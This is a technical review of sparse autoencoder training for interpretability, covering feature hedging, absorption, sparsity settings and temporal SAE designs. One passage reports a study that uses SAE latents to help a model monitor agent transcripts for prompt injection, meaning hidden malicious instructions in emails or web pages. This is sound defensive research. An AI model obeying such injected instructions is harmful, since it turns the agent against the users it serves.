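Suppose the French feature is present in 40% of activations that have the legal feature and in 10% of those that don't. The legal feature adds a unit vector $d_1$ to an activation, and the French feature adds a perpendicular unit vector $d_2$. The SAE has a latent that takes the value 1 when the legal feature is present and 0 otherwise, but it has no latent for French. Training can still adjust the latent's direction $w$ and the bias $b$.

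When the latent is off, the reconstruction is just $b$. The squared error is smallest when $b$ equals the average activation without the legal feature, which is $0.1\,d_2$. When the latent is on, the reconstruction is $b+w$, which should equal the average activation with the legal feature, $d_1+0.4\,d_2$. Therefore

$$w=(d_1+0.4\,d_2)-0.1\,d_2=d_1+0.3\,d_2$$

The 0.3 is the difference between two conditional means, which is also the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression. It doesn't depend on how common legal text is.

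With this latent, the SAE reconstructs both English and French statutes with 0.4 of the French direction, when English statutes should have none and French statutes should have 1. Adding the latent's direction to the model's activations to make its output more like legal text would also push it towards French. Training still favours the mixed latent because it lowers the average squared error, from 0.144 to 0.128 if a quarter of activations are legal.

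This calculation depends on which activations are selected, but not on their order. For example, if a corpus has 100 equally long legal texts, 40 of them French, adding 100 more French ones raises the French share to 70% and changes the latent's direction to $d_1+0.6\,d_2$.

A sampling rule can accidentally have the same kind of effect. Suppose the legal texts are 25 French statutes of 2,000 tokens each and 75 English ones of 1,000 tokens each. If a script keeps every token, 40% of the sample is French. If it instead takes the same number of tokens from each text, the French share falls to 25%, which halves the French component to 0.15.

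If the SAE also had a latent that fired whenever French was present, the best directions would be $d_1$ and $d_2$, and mixing would have no benefit. Co-occurrence therefore leads to mixing when the training setup discourages a separate latent for each feature. This can happen because the dictionary has too few latents, because too few latents can fire at once, or because the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent fires instead of two.

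### Too few latents in the dictionary

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. They trained SAEs with a single latent on artificial activations made from two perpendicular features. They drew each activation independently, so shuffling would have had no within-context correlation to remove. The prediction in the table is the difference between the conditional means.

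| Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | Predicted component of feature 2 | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | Feature 1 alone |
| 20% | 0% | 0.2 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | A mixture under a weak L1 penalty, feature 1 alone under a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

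The component in the second row is 0.25 instead of 0.2 because the encoder also responds to feature 2, so the latent fires more strongly when both features are present. Including this effect in the calculation gives 0.25.

A stronger L1 penalty helped only in the third row. There, a positive component of feature 2 in the encoder makes the latent fire when feature 2 appears alone, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. There is no extra firing to discourage in the second row, where feature 2 never appears alone, or in the fourth, where the component is negative. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the third and fourth rows, even under a weak penalty.

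To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B for 250 million tokens, then made two copies of each. They added 64 latents to one copy and trained both for another 250 million tokens. If an old latent contained part of a feature that a new latent now represents, training should remove that part from the old latent. The hedging score is the average change in the old latents along the new latents' directions, minus the change along 64 random directions.

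The score was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, though it was still above zero at 65,536. One added latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

That example is persuasive, but the scores are harder to interpret. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50% but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%, so the average change would probably shrink with width anyway. Random directions are also a weak control, because activations vary mostly along certain directions, and both the new latents and any ordinary drift in the old ones are likely to lie along them. A small positive score at 65,536 latents is therefore weak evidence of hedging.

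### Too few latents firing at once

An SAE can mix features even if its dictionary has a latent for each one. If an activation contains more features than the SAE can fire latents for, some are left out of the reconstruction, and the latents that fire can reduce the error by including part of the missing features.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on five artificial features, each present 40% of the time, so an activation contained two on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. When they started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature but none of one another.

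When the correlation was negative, the latents picked up a negative component instead. At zero correlation, they did not mix features. With an L0 below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lower error at equal L0 would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one. All of the trained SAE's latents were mixed, especially those for common features. When L0 was set too high, at 18, some latents were also mixed, but many were correct.

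The paper proves that when some activations contain more features than the number of latents the SAE can fire at once, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training would move away from it even if it started there. The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, but in the experiments, features did not mix unless they were correlated.

The bias probably explains the discrepancy, because the proof assumes an SAE without one. Without a bias, the legal latent would learn $d_1+0.4\,d_2$ and include part of any unrepresented feature that ever occurred in legal text. With a bias, the latent learns only how legal text differs from other text.

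Starting with too low an L0 can leave an SAE with wrong features even after L0 is corrected. An SAE that began at 20 and gradually moved to the correct value of 11 learned the right features, but one that began at 2 still had many wrong ones at the end. It is therefore better to start high when varying L0 during training.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and Koriagin et al. and Li both used 32. If the result holds more widely, many of the SAEs compared in studies of data handling already mix features because their L0 is too low, regardless of data order.

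The evidence is strong for artificial data and moderately good for these two small models. Sparse probing measures mixing only indirectly, because an SAE that fires more latents also gives the probe more information. But the extra information alone wouldn't explain why probing performance fell again at higher L0.

### How absorption differs

Absorption requires one feature to imply the other, not just correlate with it. "Short" implies "starts with S", for instance, and "pig" implies "mammal" in an example from Karvonen and colleagues. The SAE also has enough latents for both features, and the pressure to absorb comes from sparsity rather than reconstruction error.

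Mixing co-occurring features lowers the L1 penalty. If decoder directions have length one and both features have strength 1, separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" have activations that sum to 2 on the word "short". If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions and fires alone, the total falls to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in *A is for Absorption* with four artificial features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned them all. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, the general feature's latent kept the right decoder direction but did not fire when the specific feature was present. The specific feature's latent had both directions in its decoder. In hedging, by contrast, the unwanted feature enters the encoder and decoder in about the same way.

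In one Gemma Scope SAE, the "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as large as the main S latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so even this small component contributed a similar amount along that direction. When the researchers removed the component, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

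They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it included only cases where the general latent was completely inactive and a single other latent replaced it. Karvonen and colleagues later extended the test to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

A wide SAE can also give a combination of features its own latent even if neither feature implies the other. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this composition and gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". A latent for French law would be another example. It would be easy to interpret, but a researcher who counted only the activations of the general French latent could miss French statutes.

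### How to detect mixing

If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their decoder directions all lean the same way. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each contain 0.3 of the French direction have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(w_i,w_j)\rvert$$

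In their artificial data, this number was lowest at the correct L0. In the language models, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, close to where sparse probing performance peaked. But for one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. The researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, especially in models for biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

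A low average similarity between decoder directions is not necessarily correct, because the language model itself may give related features overlapping directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Under tight compression or with weight decay, words that occurred together got similar directions. This overlap was useful because "December", for example, helped to reconstruct "Christmas". If language models do the same, a correct SAE would have overlapping decoder directions too. The experiment didn't test SAEs or language models, but it is a good reason not to treat every pair of latents with similar directions as a training error.

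A researcher can test a particular case more directly by adding a latent. If a latent for legal text also has a French component, the researcher can initialize the new latent in the French direction and continue training. If the French component then disappears from the legal latent, the dictionary was probably too narrow. A control run without the new latent would show how much the legal latent changes from continued training alone.

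### Remedies that change the data

Resampling the corpus can remove a known correlation. In the example, keeping only one in six French legal texts would lower the French share of legal text from 40% to 10%, matching the French share of other text, and the French component would disappear. But a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs of features, and correcting one pair can disturb others. No resampling can separate "short" from "starts with S", because every instance of the word starts with S.

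Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to weaken co-occurrence without choosing pairs. They replaced a random 30% of each text's tokens with ellipses before passing it to the language model, then trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on activations from 500 million tokens. The table gives their absorption scores, where higher means less absorption.

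| L0 | Pythia-160M, ordinary text | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma 2 2B, ordinary text | Gemma 2 2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most at low L0 and slightly worsened absorption in Gemma at L0s of 80 and 160. At an L0 of 20, it also improved probes on unfamiliar data by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma. The paper attributes the gains to weaker co-occurrence. That explanation fits topics spread across a text better than it fits the absorption test, which concerns first letters, because every "short" left unmasked still starts with S.

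A simpler possible explanation is that the ellipses need few latents because they are all the same token. In a BatchTopK SAE, the latents they don't use go to other tokens. If the ellipses used none, ordinary tokens would average 20/0.7, or about 29 latents, instead of 20. Linear interpolation between the unmasked scores at L0s of 20 and 40 gives 88.5 for Pythia and 93.6 for Gemma at an L0 of 29, close to the masked scores of 88.5 and 94.6. Training an SAE on ordinary text at an L0 of 29 would be a simple test of this explanation.

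### Remedies that change the SAE

Widening the dictionary is the most direct remedy for hedging, and it removes hedging completely in the artificial examples with correlated features. But wider SAEs have more absorption and need a higher L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, and some mixing remained even at that L0. Widening a dictionary while keeping L0 at 32 may therefore replace the mixing caused by hedging with mixing caused by an L0 that is too low.

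Raising an L0 that is too low reduces both mixing and absorption, so it is the best-supported remedy for most existing SAEs. But it also makes each activation harder to interpret, since a person has to consider 200 latents instead of 32. A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU worked better than BatchTopK at high L0, perhaps because it gives each latent its own threshold.

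Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the small inner dictionary to reconstruct activations by itself. If the "starts with S" latent is in the inner dictionary and "short" is not, switching off the general latent on "short" hurts the inner reconstruction. But the inner dictionary is narrow, which increases hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner reconstructions less weight.

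In an artificial example with three equally common specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result. When the three had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The experiment on Gemma 2 2B used five nested dictionaries, each with 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including sparse probing. With ten SAEs trained per setting, the result is better supported than most SAE comparisons, but it covers only one layer of one model.

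*SynthSAEBench* compares several designs on 16,384 artificial features, using SAEs with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs identified the features best, with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no missed or false detections. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1, as expected if SAEs use co-occurrence to reconstruct features they haven't separated. The benchmark generates every activation independently, so better shuffling could not have closed the gap between the SAEs and the classifiers.

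## What is lost when every token is treated as independent?

After a shuffle, an SAE may train on one word of the tides article dozens of batches before it trains on the next word. Keeping the two words together would not help an ordinary SAE, because each term in its loss depends on a single activation (apart from the shared cut-off in BatchTopK). An SAE needs a different loss or architecture to make use of word order.

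### The loss as a prior

Lubana and colleagues describe the standard loss in terms of Bayesian inference, which combines evidence with a prior, meaning what one expects before seeing the evidence. Let $z_t$ be the latent values at token $t$ and $D$ the decoder. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$e^{-\text{loss}}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lVert x_t-Dz_t\rVert^2}\times\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda S(z_t)}$$

Up to constants, the first product is the probability of the activations given the latents, and the second is the prior on the latents. The latents that minimize the loss are therefore the most probable given the activations. The prior has one factor of the same form for each token, so it treats the latents at different tokens as independent draws from one distribution.

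Under a prior that treats tokens as independent, a latent for French is as likely to fire on 100 consecutive tokens of one text as on 100 tokens scattered across 100 texts. In real writing, the first pattern is far more likely.

TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty term, so the paper rewrites their limits on how many latents can fire as equivalent penalties. For BatchTopK, independence between tokens is only approximate, because whether a latent fires on one token depends on the activations for other tokens in the batch.

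The prior also gives the number of active latents the same distribution at every position, even though activations spread over more dimensions later in a text. TopK makes this a real constraint by allowing every token exactly $K$ latents. The other designs can use more latents for later tokens, and so can a TopK SAE if its limit is replaced with a fixed threshold.

### When nearby activations get different latents

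Lubana and colleagues also prove that when the sparsity limit is too tight, an SAE can reconstruct nearby activations with low error only if the set of active latents changes among them. They call this change support switching. Suppose activations near some point can vary in $m$ independent directions, and $K$ latents fire on each activation. If the same $K$ latents fired throughout the neighbourhood, the reconstructions could vary in at most $K$ directions. With $K$ smaller than $m$, the SAE would miss some of the variation, so its error could not be low.

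Activations on a flat patch might vary in two ways, say with the formality and the age of a text. If an SAE can fire only one latent at a time, it has to divide the patch among several latents, because each can reconstruct points only along a single line. Two almost identical activations on either side of a border then share no latents. The paper suggests that feature splitting arises this way.

The main text states the result for $K\le m$, but the proof covers only $K<m$. When $K=m=2$, for example, two latents can reconstruct a flat two-dimensional patch without any switching. The result also requires the error to be low relative to the size of the neighbourhood, so an SAE that leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained could keep the same latents across a fairly large patch.

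It is also unclear whether $K<m$ holds in practice. The dimensions that Lubana and colleagues measured describe how activations from different texts spread out, whereas $m$ describes the possible small movements around one activation. Even if their dimensions were used as estimates of $m$, the two sets of values for web text would give opposite answers at an L0 of 20, since one is roughly 90 to 120 and the other 6 to 10.

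The neighbours in the proof are close together in activation space but need not be adjacent in a text, so the result applies to word order only where activations change smoothly from one token to the next.

### What the assumption costs in practice

Learned latents can still be correlated across tokens when the prior treats tokens as independent. Similarly, a regression line fitted to daily temperatures predicts similar values for successive days, even though the model assumes that each day's error is independent. A latent for French fires on neighbouring tokens because the activations of both tokens encode French.

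Knowing that the previous token had a feature helps most when the current activation gives only weak evidence of it. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of tokens overall, but on 90% of tokens that follow one where it is present. Suppose also that the current activation contains a pattern that is five times as likely when the feature is present as when it is absent. If we ignore the previous token, the probability that the feature is present is about 5%. If we know the previous token had the feature, the probability is about 98%. If the pattern were 10,000 times as likely with the feature as without it, the probability would be at least 99% in both cases.

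This could make a latent for a whole passage's topic switch on and off from one token to the next. The latent may be among the $K$ largest on a token with few other strong features, but latents for a distinctive word may displace it on the next token. Its top examples would then share an obvious theme, but it would be unclear why it fires on one word and not on its neighbour.

Reconstruction seems to lose little, since adding earlier latents removed less than 1% of the error in the test by Luo and colleagues. The loss is larger for someone looking for the topic. The table gives results from their spliced exam questions, where linear probes tried to identify the current subject from an SAE's latents on Gemma 2 2B. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

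| Latents given to the probe | 1% of latents | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random choice | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK averaged over recent tokens, random choice | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, random choice | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The BatchTopK SAE trained on shuffled single tokens, yet its latents together identify the subject fairly well. Information about the subject is spread over many latents and is noisy on any one token.

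The second row uses the same trained SAE and replaces each latent's value with a running average in which the previous average has a weight of 0.9. With all latents available, these averages beat the Persistent SAE, a new design described below. Reconstructing activations from the averages works badly, with an EV of at most 0.33, but a researcher can reconstruct from the ordinary latents and read the topic from their averages, without training anything new. The Persistent SAE's clear advantage is that it identifies a small set of topic latents without labels.

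### Rewarding agreement between neighbours

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) keeps the ordinary encoder and decoder but changes the loss. It assigns 20% of the latents to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level group must reconstruct the activation by itself, and both groups must also reconstruct it together.

An additional contrastive loss encourages the high-level latents to stay similar from one token to the next. For pair $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, let $z_i$ be the high-level latents at one token, $z'_i$ those at the previous token, and $s$ their cosine similarity:

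$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,\,z'_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(z_i,\,z'_j)}}$$

The full loss adds a second term with the two tokens' roles swapped. In a large batch, each term is roughly a constant, minus the average similarity of true neighbours, plus the average similarity of tokens from different pairs. Without the part for different pairs, the SAE could minimise the loss with latents that never change.

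The training script loads each activation with the one before it and shuffles the pairs. This barely reduces the effective batch size, because each activation is guaranteed to share a batch with only one neighbour. Even if neighbours had a gradient correlation of 0.3, the effective batch size would still be 77% of the actual size.

Good shuffling matters more here than for an ordinary SAE because the loss uses every other pair in the batch as a contrast. If 1,024 pairs came from eight texts, about 12% of each pair's contrasts would come from its own text, and the loss would push apart latents that should be similar. Poor shuffling would therefore change the objective as well as add noise. Bhalla and colleagues also tried choosing the partner at random from all earlier tokens in the text, to encourage similar latents over longer distances.

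The experiments used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents per SAE and an L0 of 20. Probes on latents trained with the contrastive loss identified an exam question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better than probes on BatchTopK or Matryoshka latents, and identified parts of speech about as well. For every type of SAE, the sparse probes used up to 20 latents selected using the labels, which is fairer to ordinary SAEs than selecting latents at random. The Matryoshka SAE had the same 20/80 split, so the contrastive loss probably caused the gain.

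### Giving each latent its own memory

A temporal SAE needs someone to decide in advance how many latents should change slowly. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues learns this instead. Its encoder produces a sparse value $a_{j,t}$ for latent $j$ at token $t$, as usual, but the decoder receives a running average, $\bar a_{j,t}$:

$$\bar a_{j,t}=(1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t}+\lambda_j\,\bar a_{j,t-1}$$

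The coefficient $\lambda_j$ is between 0 and 0.999, and training adjusts it with the other weights. It rises if carrying the latent forward improves later reconstructions and otherwise falls. At $\lambda_j=0.9$, a latent that fires once with a value of 10 contributes 1 at that token, 0.9 at the next and 0.81 at the one after. If the latent fires with a constant value, its average takes seven tokens to pass half that value, so the average responds late when the topic changes.

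The training data has to be in order within each run of 256 tokens, but scripts can still shuffle the runs. The average starts from zero in each run. With 2,048 tokens per step, a batch contains eight runs, and at $r=0.1$ its effective size would be about 77.

Taking shorter runs from more texts would raise the effective size, to about 500 with runs of 32 tokens. The learned coefficients depend little on run length. On Pythia-160M, the median coefficient was 0.122 with runs of 32 tokens and 0.151 with runs of 512. Five different starting settings led to almost the same distribution of coefficients.

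A coefficient of 0.13, typical for Pythia-160M, leaves only 13% of a latent's value after one token. Among the paper's examples of slow latents, the largest coefficients are 0.70 for Pythia, which halves a value in about two tokens, and 0.92 for Gemma 2 2B, which halves it in about eight.

Coefficients tended to be larger in larger models, with the median rising from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. This somewhat supports the conjecture that activations from the same context have more in common in larger models. However, every dictionary had only 16,384 latents, so a larger model's activations may have been harder to reconstruct, which could by itself make information from earlier tokens more useful.

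Luo and colleagues ran a practical test on prompt injection, where an AI agent reads an email or web page containing hidden malicious instructions. They used Gemma 2 2B to monitor transcripts of another model's work. They trained probes at the end of the suspicious passage and applied them up to 350 tokens later. They included only failed attacks, so the probes could not simply detect a harmful action.

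Standard SAEs and the fast latents had the best detection accuracy at the end of the passage. Further on, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slowest 1% of latents kept a clearer signal. Adding the slow latents' directions to the monitor's activations also had the largest effect on whether it reported an injection.

Carried memory alone is unlikely to explain a signal that lasts 350 tokens. A coefficient of 0.92 leaves less than 2% of a value after 50 tokens and practically nothing after 350, although a coefficient near the limit of 0.999 would still leave about 70% after 350. The paper suggests that the same latents also keep firing because the language model's activations still contain the earlier context. If so, much of the memory is in the language model, and the SAE has learned latents that detect it.

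### Separating the predictable part

Temporal Feature Analysis, from Lubana and colleagues, splits each activation into a part that earlier activations can account for and a novel part:

1. The encoder converts the current and earlier activations into latent values, with no limit on how many can be above zero.
2. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and combines the earlier ones into a predictable code, $z_{p,t}$.
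3. The method decodes this and subtracts it from the activation.
4. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder turns the remainder into a sparse novel code, $z_{n,t}$.
5. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the sum of the two codes.

The name "predictable" is slightly inaccurate, because the current activation helps to choose the weights in step 2. The method finds the part of the current activation that could be built from past activations and does not forecast the next one. The new prior allows total latents to be correlated over time but still treats the novel codes as independent, which the paper acknowledges may be wrong. The tokens in each text must stay in order, so a script can shuffle only whole sequences.

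After training on a billion Gemma 2 2B activations, the method explained 79% of the variance on web text and 75% on code, the same as BatchTopK. On stories, it explained 73%, compared with 72% for BatchTopK.

The predictable part makes up about 80% of the reconstruction's length on web text but alone explains only 17% of the variance, probably because the average activation adds length but no variance. BatchTopK's error on the same text was 13.9% of the squared length and 21% of the variance. If BatchTopK reconstructs the average well, these figures imply that the average makes up about a third of the squared length. The predictable part alone removes 51% of the squared length, and the average, which can be predicted without context, could account for roughly two-thirds of that reduction.

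The predictable codes contain more than the mean. In 50 synthetic stories, after Lubana and colleagues subtracted the mean, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. Standard latents and novel codes showed much less of this structure. In chats, the predictable codes also separated the user's text from the assistant's.

Another test used garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The predictable codes related the parts of the sentence in much the same way as in unambiguous versions, whereas standard latents changed a lot. The paper takes this as a sign that the codes reflect the correct reading. But a code that mostly averages over the preceding words would also change little when one word changed, so the test doesn't distinguish correct parsing from insensitivity to single words.

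The strongest test placed words on a 3 × 3 grid and gave the language model a 500-word random walk between neighbouring words. Only this context contained information about the grid. The predictable codes recovered the layout clearly, while standard latents recovered it partially. Replacing the predictable code with that of another grid position changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine positions. Replacing the novel code had the expected effect for two of those four, and replacing standard latents had essentially no such effect.

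Training can fail because the predictable and novel parts compete to explain the same activation. On Llama-3.1-8B with TopK, the novel part often suddenly took over the reconstruction, leaving the predictable part useless. Switching to BatchTopK fixed this. The paper also proposes training the predictable part to reconstruct the activation by itself and the novel part to reconstruct only what remains.

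### Using other tokens as natural interventions

Neighbouring tokens can also help test whether a latent affects the language model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained tiny two-layer language models on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. Because they wrote the grammars, they knew which properties the models needed to track.

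Standard SAEs learned latents that closely matched some of these properties. One had a correlation of 0.985 with whether the token was an adjective, and another fired only when exactly one more arithmetic expression was needed to complete the sequence. But forcing either latent to high or low values had essentially no effect on the text the model generated.

Menon and colleagues borrowed a remedy from work on video, where neighbouring frames show mostly the same scene with a few changes. They treat two tokens from the same sequence as a similar natural experiment. Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the latents of the two tokens, and let $g$ be the calculation that decodes the latents and runs the rest of the language model. The added loss is the mean squared difference between

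$$g\big(\lambda l_1+(1-\lambda)l_2\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda g(l_1)+(1-\lambda)g(l_2)$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Moving part of the way from one token's latents to the other's should move the model's output the same part of the way. Each token's partner is the one with the nearest latents in the same sequence, which keeps the change small.

With this loss, latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had the expected effects. For example, strengthening the adjective latent made nouns more likely to come next. But the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply once the mix of words changed substantially.

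The method found no such latents for the bracket and arithmetic languages, or for nouns, pronouns and conjunctions in English. The loss rewards latents whose effect on the output is close to linear. In this grammar, an adjective always has the same possible successors, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The model needs attention to distinguish the two, and attention is far from linear. The new loss therefore introduces its own bias in which features the SAE finds.

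Finding a partner requires knowing which tokens belong to the same sequence, but not their order. Running the rest of the language model does require the order, so each sequence must stay intact, although whole sequences can be shuffled. The extra runs through the model increase the compute needed for each training step. Menon and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, and it would need testing on a model trained on ordinary text.

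| Method | What has to stay together | What a script can shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Nothing | Single activations |
| Temporal SAE | A token and its predecessor | Pairs |
| Persistent SAE | Runs of tokens, in order | Runs |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Whole sequences, in order | Sequences |
| Formal-languages loss | Whole sequences, in order | Sequences |

### How the new designs compare with standard SAEs

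Luo and colleagues trained five of these designs for about 500 million tokens each, with 16,384 latents and a target of 20 active latents per token. The interpretability scores and parameter counts are for Gemma 2 2B.

| Design | EV, Pythia-160M | EV, Gemma 2 2B | Automated interpretability | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 76 million |
| Matryoshka | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 76 million |
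| Temporal SAE | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 76 million |
| Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 76 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.78 (novel code only) | 1.1 billion |

None of the new designs beat BatchTopK on reconstruction. The temporal SAE also had the most unused latents, with only 75% firing at least once on Gemma, compared with 92% for BatchTopK.

The Persistent SAE's EV is slightly inflated because it fired about 23 latents per token instead of 20, and its decoder received several hundred nonzero averages, most of them small remnants of earlier firing. When Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest values per token, its EV on Gemma was 0.689, compared with 0.717 for BatchTopK. Its slowest latents had an interpretability score of only 0.79. That score may be too low, because a latent for a broad topic may fire on commas, which a description of the topic would not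 predict.

The poor result for Temporal Feature Analysis conflicts with the original paper, in which the method matched BatchTopK. Luo and colleagues trained it on half as many tokens and with a lower learning rate, and either difference could have worsened the results of a method that is hard to train. Each group probably knew best how to train its own design, so small differences in these comparisons are weak evidence that one design is better.

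The comparison also mixes architecture with data order. BatchTopK trained on shuffled tokens, whereas the Persistent SAE and Temporal Feature Analysis trained on contiguous runs. The Persistent SAE reconstructed nearly as well as BatchTopK with only eight runs in each batch. Like Conmy's early test, this suggests that correlated batches need not harm reconstruction much over a long training run. Training a standard SAE on the same eight runs per batch would have separated the two effects.

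### Is the smoothness real?

A more powerful tool can perform computation that a researcher then attributes to the language model. This objection is most serious for Temporal Feature Analysis. In the version that Luo and colleagues trained, the attention layer had about 1.07 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Pythia-160M, the model it was meant to explain. The combined code also had more than 2,600 nonzero entries per token, too many to inspect one by one.

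This problem has partial answers. Lubana and colleagues found that a much smaller attention layer reconstructed activations about as well, and that the predictable codes vary along only 20 to 30 effective directions. An attention layer trained without the novel part explained only 29 to 40% of the variance, so it isn't powerful enough to reproduce the activations by itself. The Persistent SAE largely avoids the problem because it adds one number per latent and each latent carries forward only its own value.

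But the Persistent SAE faces a different objection, that an average over time will be smooth whatever goes into it. Luo and colleagues measured the largest jump in each latent between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. On Gemma, the slow latents scored 0.26 before averaging and 0.03 after, where lower is smoother. Ordinary BatchTopK latents scored 0.14. The slow latents are therefore less smooth than ordinary ones before averaging, and all of their smoothness comes from the averaging.

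The coefficients are better evidence that the SAE learned something real. Training could have made every latent slow, but it made most of them fast, and latents with larger coefficients had directions that persisted longer in the language model's activations. Training the encoder and the coefficients together also produced better topic latents. When Luo and colleagues learned coefficients for an existing BatchTopK SAE without retraining its encoder, the slowest 1% of latents scored at most 0.56 on the subject test, compared with 0.80 for the Persistent SAE.

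The evidence for the temporal SAE is more mixed. Its high-level latents were smoother than its low-level ones on Gemma (0.10 versus 0.15) but less smooth on Pythia (0.18 versus 0.11). The two groups also didn't clearly differ in how long their directions persisted in the model's activations. The contrastive loss may still have made the high-level latents' activations more similar across adjacent tokens overall, since the smoothness measure considers only each latent's largest jump. But being in the high-level group is not good evidence that a latent represents something long-lasting.

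A more direct check would be to train a Persistent SAE on text with no lasting topic. Luo and colleagues built such text by joining sentences from different documents, but used it only to study standard SAEs. If the Persistent SAE still learned as many slow latents, their slowness would come mainly from the SAE's design or from patterns within sentences. If most of the slow latents disappeared, they would depend on the longer context that shuffling removes.
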